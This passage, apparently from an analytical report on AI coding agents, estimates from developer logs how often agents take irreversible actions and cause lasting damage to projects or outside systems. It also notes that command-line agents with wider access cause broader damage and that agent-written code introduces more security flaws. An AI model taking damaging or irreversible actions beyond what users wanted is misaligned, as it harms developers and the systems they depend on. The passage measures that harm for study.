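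At 40 actions per session, the developers' agents took roughly 800,000 actions. If 0.8 percent of those were irreversible, that would be about 6,600. Coding agents may well take fewer irreversible actions than the average agent, but even a tenth of that rate would mean 660, compared with 11 cases of lasting damage. Users must have wanted most irreversible actions, or at least didn't complain about them. The table of chances above therefore doesn't show how often agents cause serious harm.

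The figure of 11 is probably too low. Tang and colleagues could count only problems that a developer noticed and mentioned to the agent. Some of their logs came through the same tool as SWE-chat. That tool attaches sessions to saved code, and Baumann and colleagues warn that a session may never appear if the user abandons all of its output. The model that graded the severity of each episode matched human experts' ratings only 64 percent of the time, which makes a count as small as 11 very uncertain. Developers who publish their logs may also be more careful than most, or may keep their riskier systems private.

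The kind of damage seems to have depended on what the agent could reach. Among damaging episodes in code editors, where people tend to work closely with the agent, 14 percent affected the wider project or outside systems. The figure was 39 percent for agents run from the command line, where people delegate larger jobs and the agent more often deploys software or calls outside services. Yet developers using the command line objected less often per prompt. The two settings also differ in their agents and tasks, so this comparison can't separate the effect of longer runs from that of wider access.

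The best sign in these logs that footprint grows with the amount of work comes from security flaws, a less visible kind of harm. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on code before and after each commit. It found 0.12 new flaws per 1,000 lines in sessions where people wrote all the committed code, and 0.47 where the agent wrote nearly all of it. In Jellyfish's data, the longest runs with little human involvement added an average of about 11,800 lines each. If all those lines were committed, the higher rate would mean five or six new flaws per run. This estimate is rough because it combines data from two unrelated groups of developers, and people who let an agent write everything may run less careful projects to begin with. But these flaws do accumulate line by line, so a cap that halved the amount of code would remove about half of them.
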